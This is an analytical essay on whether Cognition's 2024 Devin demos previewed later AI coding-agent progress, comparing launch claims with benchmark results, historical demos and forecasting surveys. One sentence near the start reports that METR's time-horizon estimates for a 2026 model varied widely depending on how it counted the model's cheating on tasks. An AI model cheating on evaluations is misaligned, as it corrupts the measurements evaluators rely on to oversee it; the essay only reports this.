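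By the middle of 2026, METR was running out of hard enough tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of its estimates of the model's time horizon robust, since they ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 depending on how it counted the model's cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a suite of much longer, more open-ended tasks. Progress continued on tasks that software can check. The models did worse where success depended on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

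### The same lengths of task at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the rate at which agents completed the company's own researchers' tasks without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These rates are much lower than METR's curves suggest. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a success rate of about 60% on a six-hour task, and OpenAI was using newer models by October. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data and similar data from Google, that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that agents can handle, and that the gap is growing.

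Naam seems right about the level. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR compares the horizon to the work of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. A task inside OpenAI may depend on months of earlier decisions and on software that exists nowhere else. The trend is harder to interpret. Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which is not slow, and researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold the measured rate down. OpenAI also made the estimates itself, though a company that wanted to impress people would probably have chosen more flattering ones.

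Agents met the claim about long engineering work on self-contained tasks sometime between August 2025 and February 2026, but in October 2026 they still failed most four-to-eight-hour research tasks inside a leading AI company.

### Training a model and publishing an app

In one launch video, Devin used a link to a research repository to set up the fine-tuning (further training on new data) of a language model. The closest benchmark is METR's RE-Bench, which has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning the early language model GPT-2 or making code run faster on a graphics chip. The starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 at the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved the 2025 score on five of the seven problems.

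An agent that beats the expert baseline on average has clearly done more than the video showed, so the claim had come true on prepared problems within about 21 months. Agents again did less well in OpenAI's internal data, where they succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Launching a run is closer to what Devin did in the video, but OpenAI's training systems are presumably far more complicated than a public repository, so agents could have a much higher success rate on the video's task.

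The best evidence on building and deploying an app is the App Store trial that Kapoor and colleagues ran in 2026, about two years after the launch. Publishing an iPhone app was a much longer job than building the small website in Cognition's demo, so agents could probably build and deploy such a website well before 2026. But because the trial was a single run, it provides no success rate.

### Engineering interviews

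Outlook Business and other outlets repeated Cognition's claim that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies. Cognition did not name the companies or disclose the questions, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

Twenty months later Anthropic made a similar claim with more detail. When it announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said the model had scored higher than any human candidate on its two-hour take-home exam for performance engineering applicants. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that its method selected from several attempts by the model. The result is similar to pass@k but with the selection made inside the system, which is fair if the system can identify its best attempt without seeing the grade. This is better evidence than Cognition gave, but it still comes from a vendor, and a test for choosing among human applicants doesn't necessarily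 predict how a model will do the job.

### Paid freelance work

Two 2025 studies that took their tasks from real freelance work reached very different results. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,488 software jobs from Upwork, the marketplace that appeared in Cognition's video. The jobs all concerned the software of one company, Expensify, and had paid freelancers $1 million in total, from $50 for small bug fixes to $32,000 for a new feature. In about half of them, the model had to write code, which the researchers scored with tests that imitate a user clicking through the application. In the rest, it had to choose the best of several freelancers' proposals, and it succeeded if it matched the original manager's choice.

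The best model in the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26.2% of the coding jobs in the public part of the benchmark and made the right choice in 44.9% of the management ones. In November 2025 OpenAI reported 79.9% on the coding jobs for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming. This score is vendor-reported, and OpenAI also created the benchmark. If the score is roughly right, agents went from completing about a quarter of such jobs to most of them within a year.

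OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and whether a model could complete it, according to METR's note of January 2026. This is odd because price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and the note's writer did not know the reason. The finding makes it risky to infer from an agent's earnings on the benchmark how hard its successful jobs were.

SWE-Lancer also leaves out the part of freelancing that Devin got wrong in its demo video, giving the client what they asked for. A SWE-Lancer job comes with the right repository, a written description and a test that defines success. The model never has to ask a client what they want or persuade them to accept the result.

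The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as game development, architecture, animation and data analysis, along with the client's brief and the files the freelancer had received. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects.

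Most of those projects called for pictures, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than code, so the result is weak evidence about coding jobs. The agents were also a year older than those of late 2026, and a new test might give quite different results. But Wu did not limit the sentence about "real jobs on Upwork" to programming, and readers who took it broadly were badly wrong for at least 19 months. Agents met the narrower claim about coding jobs by November 2025, judging by OpenAI's score for well-specified jobs at one company.

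### Doing an engineer's job

Cognition published its own assessment of Devin in November 2025, written as an employee's annual appraisal. *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) describes the product as good at tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Its main figure is the share of Devin's pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that customers merged, or accepted, which rose from 34% to 67% in a year.

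Many of the examples involve repeating a change across a large amount of old code. Devin took three to four hours per file to convert a bank's hundreds of thousands of files from a proprietary format, compared with 30 to 40 hours for human engineers. Devin spent a minute and a half on each security vulnerability at another customer, where developers had spent an average of 30 minutes. It also contributed about a third of the changes to Cognition's own web application.

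Devin's 67% merge rate is a share of pull requests rather than assigned tasks, so tasks that Devin abandoned before opening one may not be counted. Customers also choose what to assign, and if they learned over the year which jobs suited Devin, the rate would have risen even without any improvement in the product. Some merged changes may have needed human corrections first. Cognition attributes part of the rise to Devin's better understanding of large codebases, which is plausible given how much the underlying models had improved, but its figures can't separate that effect from customers choosing more suitable tasks.

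Cognition acknowledged in the review that Devin could not take an ambiguous project from start to finish as a senior engineer would, and that it usually did worse when the user kept adding information after it had started. Twenty months earlier, in March 2024, Wu had written that Devin "accepts feedback" and works through design choices with the user, and in one of the demos Devin added features to a website as the user requested them.

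Outside users had noticed the same thing earlier. In early 2025 the Stanford researcher and an undergraduate colleague used Devin for a month, partly because Cognition advertised it as a collaborative teammate. They grouped its failures, along with those Answer.AI had recorded, into types that included poor communication with the user and a poor grasp of the current state of the work. The researcher still called Devin a solid step and said it was the only agent, besides her own, that she had been able to use over several sessions.

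tuliren (2025), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, reached a similar compromise in *Thoughts on Devin after four months*. Devin disappointed him at first, but by April 2025 he had learned to expect it to do 30 to 50% of a task, and on those terms he thought the subscription was worth keeping at $500 a month. He compared it to having three to five interns per engineer, with the engineer finishing their work. Devin still couldn't add Storybook, a common tool for developing interface components, to a nearly empty web application.

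Passing tests is also a lower standard than the one a project's developers apply. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge, because of missing documentation, thin testing or poor code quality. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review agents' patches that had passed its tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their patches after review as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected patches may have needed only one more revision.

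If half of the passing patches are unacceptable, an agent that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified would get about 40% of its fixes merged at the first attempt. That is several times what Devin could have managed in March 2024, but still less than half of the fixes. The claim that agents can contribute to mature projects, read strictly, may therefore have come true a year or more later than the benchmark scores suggest.

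Evidence on whole projects is also mixed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with similar projects that did not. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but the increase faded, while code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic quality checks stayed higher. Developers were supervising the tool, so the study can't show how an agent would do alone, but it suggests that part of the speed comes from postponing work that a careful engineer would have done at once.

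Some well-known practitioners place the turning point at the end of 2025. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, recounts that Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and co-founder of OpenAI, dismissed AI as slop in October 2025 but by December was describing an earthquake in his profession. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had also believed that AI was in a slump, and came to see Claude Opus 4.5 as the breakthrough. Twyman's account is second-hand, and impressions on social media had overrated Devin. But Karpathy had been publicly sceptical only two months earlier, so his change of mind is more informative than an enthusiast's praise. It also coincided with the rise in METR's time horizons.

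These programmers praised an agent that they directed. Nobody has yet shown an agent doing a software engineer's whole job, which would include deciding what to build, working with colleagues and answering for the result over months. OpenAI wrote in its own report that people remained central to AI development, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed in November 2026. Cognition, in its appraisal, called Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution", and of those two skills, execution is closer to what the launch label promised.

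### The claims one by one

Evidence from outside Cognition supports few of these claims for Devin itself. Most of the benchmark results come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models running in scaffolds that Cognition did not build. Devin's merge rates suggest that it improved along with those models, at least on the kind of work its customers gave it. Each lag runs from March 2024 to the first good evidence that any system had met the claim.

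| Launch claim | First good evidence | Lag | Verdict | Devin itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes reported bugs in open-source projects | 55.0% and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, late 2024 (vendor-reported) | 9 months | Met for passing tests; in part for fixes that maintainers would merge | 13.86% on the original set in 2024; no score in Cognition's 2025 review |
| Carries out long engineering tasks | METR: GPT-5 at 3.6 hours, August 2025; Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, February 2026 | 17 to 23 months | Met on self-contained tasks at 50% reliability; in part on real research work | No METR estimate; Cognition names junior tasks of 4 to 8 hours |
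| Trains and fine-tunes AI models | Above the expert baseline on RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 21 months | Met on prepared problems; in part inside OpenAI | One video |
| Builds and deploys an app | App Store trial, 2026 (one run) | About 2 years | Met at least once; success rate unknown | One video of a small website |
| Passes engineering interviews | Anthropic's take-home exam, November 2025 (vendor-reported) | 20 months | Met in part | Cognition's statement only |
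| Completes paid freelance jobs | 79.9% on SWE-Lancer's coding jobs, November 2025 (vendor-reported) | 20 months | Met for well-specified coding jobs; unmet for freelance work in general as of October 2025 | One disputed video |
| Takes feedback and adjusts during a task | No success rate | None | Unmet for Devin as of November 2025; unclear for other agents | A weakness, according to Cognition |
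| Does a software engineer's job | None by November 2026 | Over 32 months | Unmet | Junior at execution, according to Cognition |

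## Whether the demos foretold that progress or merely preceded it

Agents can now do a good part of what Cognition's Devin videos showed in March 2024, but that alone doesn't make the videos a preview. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the clearest statement of the view that they were. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI systems would look like remote employees, able to take on a big project and work on it alone for weeks. He called Devin a "very early peek" at such a system and "a useful teaser of the sort of thing coming soon", but admitted he did not know how well it worked in practice.

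The admission doesn't sink the argument, since even a poor product can point in the right direction. But the argument needs all of these to be true:

- The demo showed a real instance of the capability.
- The capability became common within a stated time.
- The demo gave observers information that the trend in measured results did not.
- Later systems worked for the reasons on display in the demo.

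Devin's launch showed real bug fixes, which outsiders could check by running the tests on the edits Cognition published. The Upwork video showed a different job from the one the client had posted, so it can't have previewed agents completing that job.

Aschenbrenner's own forecast hardly uses Devin and would have been much the same without it. He extrapolates growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each by a factor of about three per year, and adds "unhobbling", the removal of obvious handicaps such as a model's lack of tools or of time to think. He cites Devin once in this accounting, writing that GPT-4 solves about 2% of SWE-bench but 14 to 23% with Devin's scaffolding. The upper figure probably comes from Cognition's side experiment in which Devin had access to the final tests, a result Cognition said could not be compared with other scores. Cognition's technical report also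 did not name the models inside Devin, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the score came from the scaffold.

### What the launch added to the measured trend

Aschenbrenner was right that a scaffold could multiply GPT-4's score, but the good evidence came from Princeton University. About three weeks after Devin's launch, a team there that included creators of SWE-bench released SWE-agent, the open-source system that resolved 12.5% of the full benchmark. It used GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced the previous November. Yang and colleagues report that the same model scored only 1.31% when a retrieval program picked the files and the model wrote a patch without running anything. The Decoder, which gave an early score of 12.29%, noted that SWE-agent nearly matched Devin. Chance could easily account for the gap between the two systems.

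The Princeton team kept the same model and changed the commands it could use. In an ordinary Linux shell, GPT-4 Turbo had trouble editing a few lines in the middle of a file. SWE-agent gave it a viewer that shows up to 100 lines at a time, search commands that return at most 50 results, and an edit command that rejects changes with certain syntax errors and prompts the model to retry. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained bug fixes, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% with retrieval, 11% with a plain shell and 18% with SWE-agent's commands. A search command that showed results one at a time lowered the score to 12%, from 15.7% with no special search command. The model tended to page through every result and could exhaust its budget.

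SWE-agent made it much more likely that Cognition's score was genuine, because an academic team had reached about the same level with a publicly available model and open code. It also made Cognition's launch nearly redundant as evidence. Three weeks after the launch, SWE-agent provided a score on four times as many problems, code that anyone could inspect, and a comparison that isolated the effect of the scaffold.

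Observers still learned something from the launch, because the published trend on SWE-bench was misleading in early March 2024. It covered only models that wrote a patch without trying anything out, and even Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released eight days before Devin's launch, reached only 3.79% that way. Devin's score was the first prominent sign that agents could do several times better, and it came about three weeks before observers would have found this out anyway. They could learn it from the score without watching any of the videos.

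The videos suggested that one agent could fix bugs, deploy a website and fine-tune a language model. SWE-bench has no tasks of the last two kinds, so the videos may have offered evidence that the benchmark did not. But other measurements from around that time also suggested that agents could improve at varied tasks. According to Aschenbrenner, success on a varied set of METR agent tasks rose from 5% with the base version of GPT-4 to 20% with the version that OpenAI released, and to nearly 40% with further training, tools and scaffolding. He also cites an Epoch AI survey of such techniques, which found that they typically help as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Someone who knew these figures would already have expected a good scaffold to help with many kinds of computer work. Others might have learned this from the videos, along with an inflated idea of how often it worked.

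The launch may also have caused some of the later progress. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) credits Devin with inspiring "a significant body of work" on agents for SWE-bench, and one open-source project called itself OpenDevin. But *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) says that several research groups, including SWE-agent's, proposed their agents in parallel with Devin's announcement. Later projects could well owe something to Devin, but SWE-agent was probably developed in parallel, since three weeks is very little time to design such a system, tune it and run it on 2,294 problems.

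If the launch did have this effect, it had some predictive value even if the video was misleading, because a demo that draws people and money to a problem makes progress on that problem more likely. I expect the effect was small for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because both companies had strong commercial reasons to improve at coding anyway.

### Whether later agents worked for the reasons on display

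Aschenbrenner described Devin as an early prototype of unlocking abilities that models already had. In test results since then, better scaffolds account for a fairly small share of agents' improvement, whereas they would account for most of it if his explanation were complete.

For part of 2024, the best open-source score on SWE-bench Lite belonged to a system that was hardly an agent at all. In Agentless, the program fixes the order of the steps in advance:

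1. The model sees a tree of the project's files and names the ones that probably need changing. It then narrows these down to classes and functions, and finally to particular lines.
2. It writes several candidate patches.
3. It writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The program runs these and the project's existing tests, ranks the patches by the results, and submits the best one.

In Agentless, the model never decides what to do next. Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 problems (32%) at a cost of $0.70 each. SWE-agent had managed 18%, though with an older model. Xia and colleagues argued that agents at the time could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and that a single wrong step could spoil everything after it. OpenAI adopted Agentless to show the coding performance of GPT-4o and o1 and, according to the benchmark's own site (SWE-bench, 2025), used it again for GPT-5. Agentless showed that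 a program could compete with the open-source agents of the time without the autonomy viewers saw in Cognition's videos. Xia and colleagues claimed the lead only among open-source systems, though, so the result doesn't show that autonomy was a handicap.

Cognition's own experiments also suggested that the model mattered a great deal. *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) describes a test in which the company replaced GPT-4o with o1 models in key parts of a simplified version of Devin. Performance on Cognition's internal benchmark improved significantly. In one task, Devin had to analyse the sentiment of a social media post, and a software library failed with a misleading error message. With GPT-4o, Devin often went astray. With o1-preview and the same scaffold, it consistently looked up the problem online and installed an older version of the library, which was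 the correct fix. However, the benchmark is private, and OpenAI had given Cognition early access to o1, so Cognition had some reason to report favourably on the model.

The clearest evidence comes from mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench team released in July 2025. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. The model writes one shell command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit of 250 steps or $3. It has no special viewer, search command or editor. According to SWE-bench, it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified at release. The prompt still gives some help by recommending that the model reproduce the bug first and test the fix afterwards.

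Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models independently, uses mini-SWE-agent for nearly all its results. The table lists some of those scores beside results for the same models in other scaffolds. The GPT-4 Turbo row comes from the Princeton team, and the 80.9% is Anthropic's own figure.

| Model | Task set | Simple shell loop | Other scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
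| GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 11.0% | 18.0% (SWE-agent) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 76.4% | 80.9% (Anthropic's setup) |
| GPT-5.5 | Verified | 82.6% | 76.4% (OpenAI's Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 88.6% | 85.8% (Anthropic's Claude Code) |

In 2024 a carefully designed set of commands raised the score by more than half. By late 2025 Anthropic's setup added perhaps four points, and in 2026 the simple loop did better than the companies' own coding products. That last comparison may be unfair, because Claude Code spent about two minutes and $0.67 on each problem while the simple loop spent over nine minutes and $1.92. The products may have been running with settings that favour speed. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 looks reliable, since the SWE-bench team got 76.8% in its own run. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they did not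 come from the labs.

Better models raised scores even when the scaffold stayed nearly constant. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 scored 69% and Claude Opus 5, released about a year later, scored 97%. On the 42 problems that would take a person one to four hours, scores rose from 26% to 90%. Comparison with 2024 is rougher, because GPT-4 Turbo's score of 11% with a plain shell was on the Lite set. Even if the Verified set were easy enough to triple that score to 33%, better models would still account for 64 points of the rise to 97%. Some of that gain may come from memorization, because the problems and their solutions have been public for years.

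The basic agent loop from the March 2024 demos has lasted, and mini-SWE-agent still uses it. But Cognition did not invent this loop, which researchers call ReAct after a paper from October 2022. SWE-agent used it too. The part of the demo that lasted was therefore already public, and high scores no longer require whatever Cognition had added.

Scaffold and model are harder to separate than these comparisons suggest, because companies now train models to work as agents, which builds into the model some of what a scaffold once supplied. Cognition was doing this by September 2024, when it reported that the production version of Devin used models further trained on its own data.

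Cognition's account of training Devin may contain the best argument that the demos foretold progress. One of the training tasks was to build and host a dashboard from a live data feed. Devin failed most of the time, but Cognition wrote that it occasionally succeeded and could learn from those successes. This method needs some successes to train on, and an agent that succeeds even occasionally will produce them after enough tries. A rare success, even a heavily selected one, can therefore be a sign that reliable performance is within reach.

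The method depends on recognising success automatically. For the dashboard, Cognition had a second agent log in and check, for example, that there were more than five graphs and that a power gauge was within 10% of 170 kilowatts. This fits the order in which the launch claims came true. Bug fixing, where tests already exist, came first. Taking feedback during a task is much harder to grade. Cognition was already training Devin with simulated users in 2024, but it still listed mid-task changes as a weakness in November 2025. Demos of tasks that can be checked automatically are probably better previews of later capability than demos of tasks that a client has to judge.

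### A preview needs a deadline

Almost any demo of a possible technology will eventually count as a preview if there is no deadline. Suppose a capability has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, and a demo of it carries no information. The capability will arrive within two years of the demo 36% of the time, within five years 67% of the time, and within ten years 89% of the time. A demo counts as evidence only if it makes arrival by a fixed date more likely than it would have seemed without the demo.

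Gergely traces promises to do without programmers back to COBOL, a 1959 programming language meant to let business people with no programming background write their own software. Instead, it created demand for COBOL programmers. If AI systems now let managers build software by describing it, that hardly means the promise of COBOL foretold them.

Cognition gave no deadline for Devin because Wu was describing what it could already do. With a one-year deadline, only the bug-fixing claim would pass. With a two-year deadline, most of the specific claims would pass, at least for well-specified tasks, but the label "software engineer" would still fail. Aschenbrenner set a deadline of the end of 2027 for his larger prediction, so it can be checked then.

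Machine translation is an older test case. On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the organisers had chosen sentences to suit them. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that translation by computer might be achieved in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

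In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed the field for the US agencies that funded it, saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. Its report called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". American funding fell sharply afterwards.

The 1954 Georgetown demo was a false preview if judged by Dostert's deadline, but a true one if the deadline is ignored, since billions of people can now get a decent translation on a phone. Georgetown deserves a little more credit than the missed deadline suggests, because a veteran of its project went on to build Systran, which the US Air Force was using by about 1970 for rough translations from Russian. But modern systems learn from enormous collections of text rather than hand-written rules of grammar, so they work for reasons the demo did not show. ALPAC's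 pessimism also looks mistaken now. A missed deadline is good evidence against the forecast that came with a demo, but much weaker evidence that the capability will never arrive.

Tesla's self-driving video of October 2016 opened with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. That same month, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, which did not happen. According to a January 2023 Reuters report, Tesla's director of Autopilot software testified under oath that the car in the video had followed a route Tesla mapped in advance, that drivers had taken control during practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park.

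Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, using cars with laser sensors and detailed maps. Tesla's customers had a system that did not use such maps. The prepared map was the part of Tesla's video that most resembled what worked four years later, but the caption did not mention it.

### The demos that people forget

People tend to remember a demo as a preview if the technology succeeds and to forget it otherwise. Suppose 20 out of 100 demos come true, and people later remember 15 of those successes but only 8 of the 80 failures. They will think about 65% of demos come true.

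This effect may have influenced an example that Aschenbrenner chose in 2024, when he already knew how much later models had improved. He recalls text samples from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, including a "very-cherry-picked" story about unicorns and a passage on the American Civil War that was the best of 10 tries. A year later, GPT-3 could stay coherent over several paragraphs much more consistently. The GPT-2 samples were good previews, and the stated number of tries made the Civil War passage easier to interpret.

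The table lists five other launches from 2022 to 2024. All drew wide attention and promised an agent or something close to one.

| System | Launch | Claim | First independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept's ACT-1 | September 2022 | Carries out requests by operating a web browser and office software | None known |
| Google's Gemini | December 2023 | Talks in real time about what a camera sees, as an edited video implied | About December 2024, when the public could use similar features |
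| Rabbit's r1 | January 2024 | A pocket device that operates apps for its owner | None known; early reviewers found that few apps worked |
| Magic | February 2024 | Is building a "superhuman software engineer" | None known |
| Cosine's Genie | August 2024 | 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified | None known; Cosine kept the agent's working steps private |

Google acknowledged making its video with still images and written prompts, so the footage did not show the live conversation that viewers thought they were watching. Magic's claim hardly counts as a demo, since Gergely saw neither a product nor a demo behind it. Genie came with a score on a public benchmark, so in principle it is the easiest of the five cases to check.

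At most one of the five systems got independent confirmation within about a year, which seems to count against the view that the demos previewed real progress. Devin would also do badly by that standard, because most of the evidence that its launch claims came true is about other companies' agents. If a claim counts as having come true once any company achieves it, at least three of the five have. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could operate a browser by early 2025, several companies offer live conversation about video, and many models now score far above 43.8%. The clearest exception is Magic's claim of a superhuman engineer.

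Neither count gives a usable base rate. One success in five fits an underlying rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, and even that range assumes a random sample. These launches were chosen because they were famous, and a launch can become famous through either spectacular success or embarrassing failure. A proper base rate would require a list of demos compiled at launch, with a deadline for each claim, and a matching list of capabilities that arrived without a demo.

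## Whether demos led forecasters astray

A demo misleads a forecaster if it leaves their forecast further from the outcome than it would have been without the demo. On a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

A forecaster can overreact to a demo and still end up with a more accurate forecast. Suppose someone expects a benchmark score of 20%, raises the forecast to 55% after a demo, and the score turns out to be 40%. The new forecast is too high, but the error has fallen from 20 points to 15. The demo would have increased the error only if the forecaster had gone above 60%. In general, forecasters who revise in the right direction become less accurate only if they revise by more than twice the right amount.

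Nobody can observe f₀ once a forecaster has seen the demo. Asking for it later doesn't help much, because by then the forecaster may know the outcome. Other news can also change forecasts. Claude 3 Opus and SWE-agent both came out within a month of Devin, so a forecast from April 2024 might reflect any of the three. A sensible change to a forecast can also turn out badly on a single question by chance. The usable evidence comes from people who wrote down their reasons and from groups who answered the same question before and after an announcement.

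### The LessWrong discussion of Devin

About a week after the launch, readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, commented on Zvi Mowshowitz's post about Devin. Mowshowitz usually distrusts demos but made an exception for this one, partly because Patrick Collison vouched for it. A commenter pointed out that Collison was an investor in Cognition. Mowshowitz also misread the benchmark score, writing that Devin could do real jobs on Upwork 13.8% of the time, when Cognition had measured that rate on GitHub issues. Another commenter corrected him, but the AI-generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum repeated the mistake.

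The misreading was a serious mistake in principle, because a software issue checked by automatic tests is a much more clearly defined task than a client's request. But the false figure may have been close for simple coding jobs. GPT-4o, released two months after Devin, completed 8% of the coding jobs in the public part of SWE-Lancer.

The Devin demo also did little visible harm to Mowshowitz's forecast. He assumed that the 13.8% were the easiest jobs, and he agreed with a sceptical AI executive, Bindu Reddy, that automating software engineering was at least three to five years away. That forecast has not failed, since three years from the launch is March 2027 and no agent was doing the whole job in late 2026. Mowshowitz did write that the world was a lot closer to automation than it had looked a week earlier, but he gave no earlier number, so we can't tell how much Devin changed his view.

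A commenter in the same discussion had bet a friend, at even odds, that someone would create an agent scoring at least 80% on SWE-bench within six months. The commenter lost and paid the friend. At the end of 2024, more than nine months after the launch, the best accepted score on the original benchmark was only 29.38%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site.

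Devin's launch almost certainly misled the person who offered a bet at even odds on a score of 80% within six months. Even odds imply a probability of about one half. Without Devin, that probability would have been close to zero, because the previous best score without help was 1.96%.

Yet the commenter had not believed Cognition's marketing, and predicted in the same comment that Devin would turn out to be a heap of prompts and workarounds on top of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The commenter seems to have reasoned that if something so crude could score 13.86%, large jumps were close, but knew too little about the benchmark to see how hard 80% would be. Someone else in the discussion suggested that 80% might be out of reach, because some tests required the code to use a particular name that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI's reviewers later screened out about two-thirds of the problems they examined,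 many for reasons of this kind. After losing, the commenter advised anyone betting on a benchmark to "understand it deeply and not just bet on vibes".

Months later another participant plotted SWE-bench scores against model release dates and fitted a polynomial curve, which reached 80% in November 2025. The plot probably dates from August 2024, since the person with the bet replied that about a month remained. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025, which makes the extrapolation look very accurate.

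Some of that was luck. Polynomials are notoriously unstable beyond the data they fit, and this one was extrapolated 15 months ahead. The curve was also probably fitted to scores on the original benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.5's score is on the easier Verified set. The participant had about five more months of scores than the person who made the bet, so comparing their forecasts is not a fair test of trends against demos. Still, extrapolating the trend did not require judging Devin.

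In *Breakthrough in AI agents*, the post that carried the faulty summary, Siebe Rozendal wrote that he had been hoping autonomous agents were a few years away. Devin made him very concerned, and he asked what he could send to members of the European Parliament. Agents improved quickly over the next year and a half, so his expectations had moved in the right direction. A false statistic may well have been part of the reason, in which case Devin's launch misled him but also improved his forecast.

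### Forecasts before and after o3

The best before-and-after comparison comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. In it, 421 respondents predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced o3 three weeks after the survey opened. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 had forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

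OpenAI announced o3 mainly with benchmark scores, about four months before the public could use the model. The survey therefore tests how people respond to vendor-reported scores and is only indirect evidence about videos.

Forecasts changed most on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score before o3 was 2%, and OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark and later reviewed the survey, says the median forecast made before o3 was "around 30%" below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. These gaps must be in percentage points, at least for the earlier group, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24% had already exceeded that group's median. The median forecast was therefore about 11% before the announcement and about 50%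 after it.

Forecasters who knew about o3 overreacted, but their error was about a third of the earlier group's. They would have had to forecast above 70% to do worse than that group. OpenAI's reported score was probably also too high. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and o3's highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was about 18.7%. The announcement still improved the typical forecast, because forecasts made without it were so low.

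At least one forecaster considered a score above 70% plausible. Epoch AI's reviewer had argued in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he recalls thinking that even 75% was not unreasonable. He lists reading too much into o3 as one of his two mistakes. A forecast of 75% would have been slightly less accurate than the median forecast from before the announcement.

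The leaderboard, which covers all the questions, suggests that seeing o3's scores helped forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, came 41st overall but eighth among those who forecast before o3 was announced. The top 41 places therefore went to 8 of the 138 early forecasters (6%) and 33 of the 275 later ones (12%). His colleague Thomas Larsen came 16th overall and 14th among the later group, so only two early forecasters finished above him. One was Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, who forecast on 13 December, a week before the announcement, and came third. However, later respondents also had up to several weeks of other news, and people who answer a survey late may differ from people who answer early.

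### How the survey's forecasts turned out

Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of all respondents with the outcomes. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and 111 to 149 of them gave a valid range on each question. If people judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges should contain the outcome.

| Question | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome at end of 2025 | Ranges containing the outcome |
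|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
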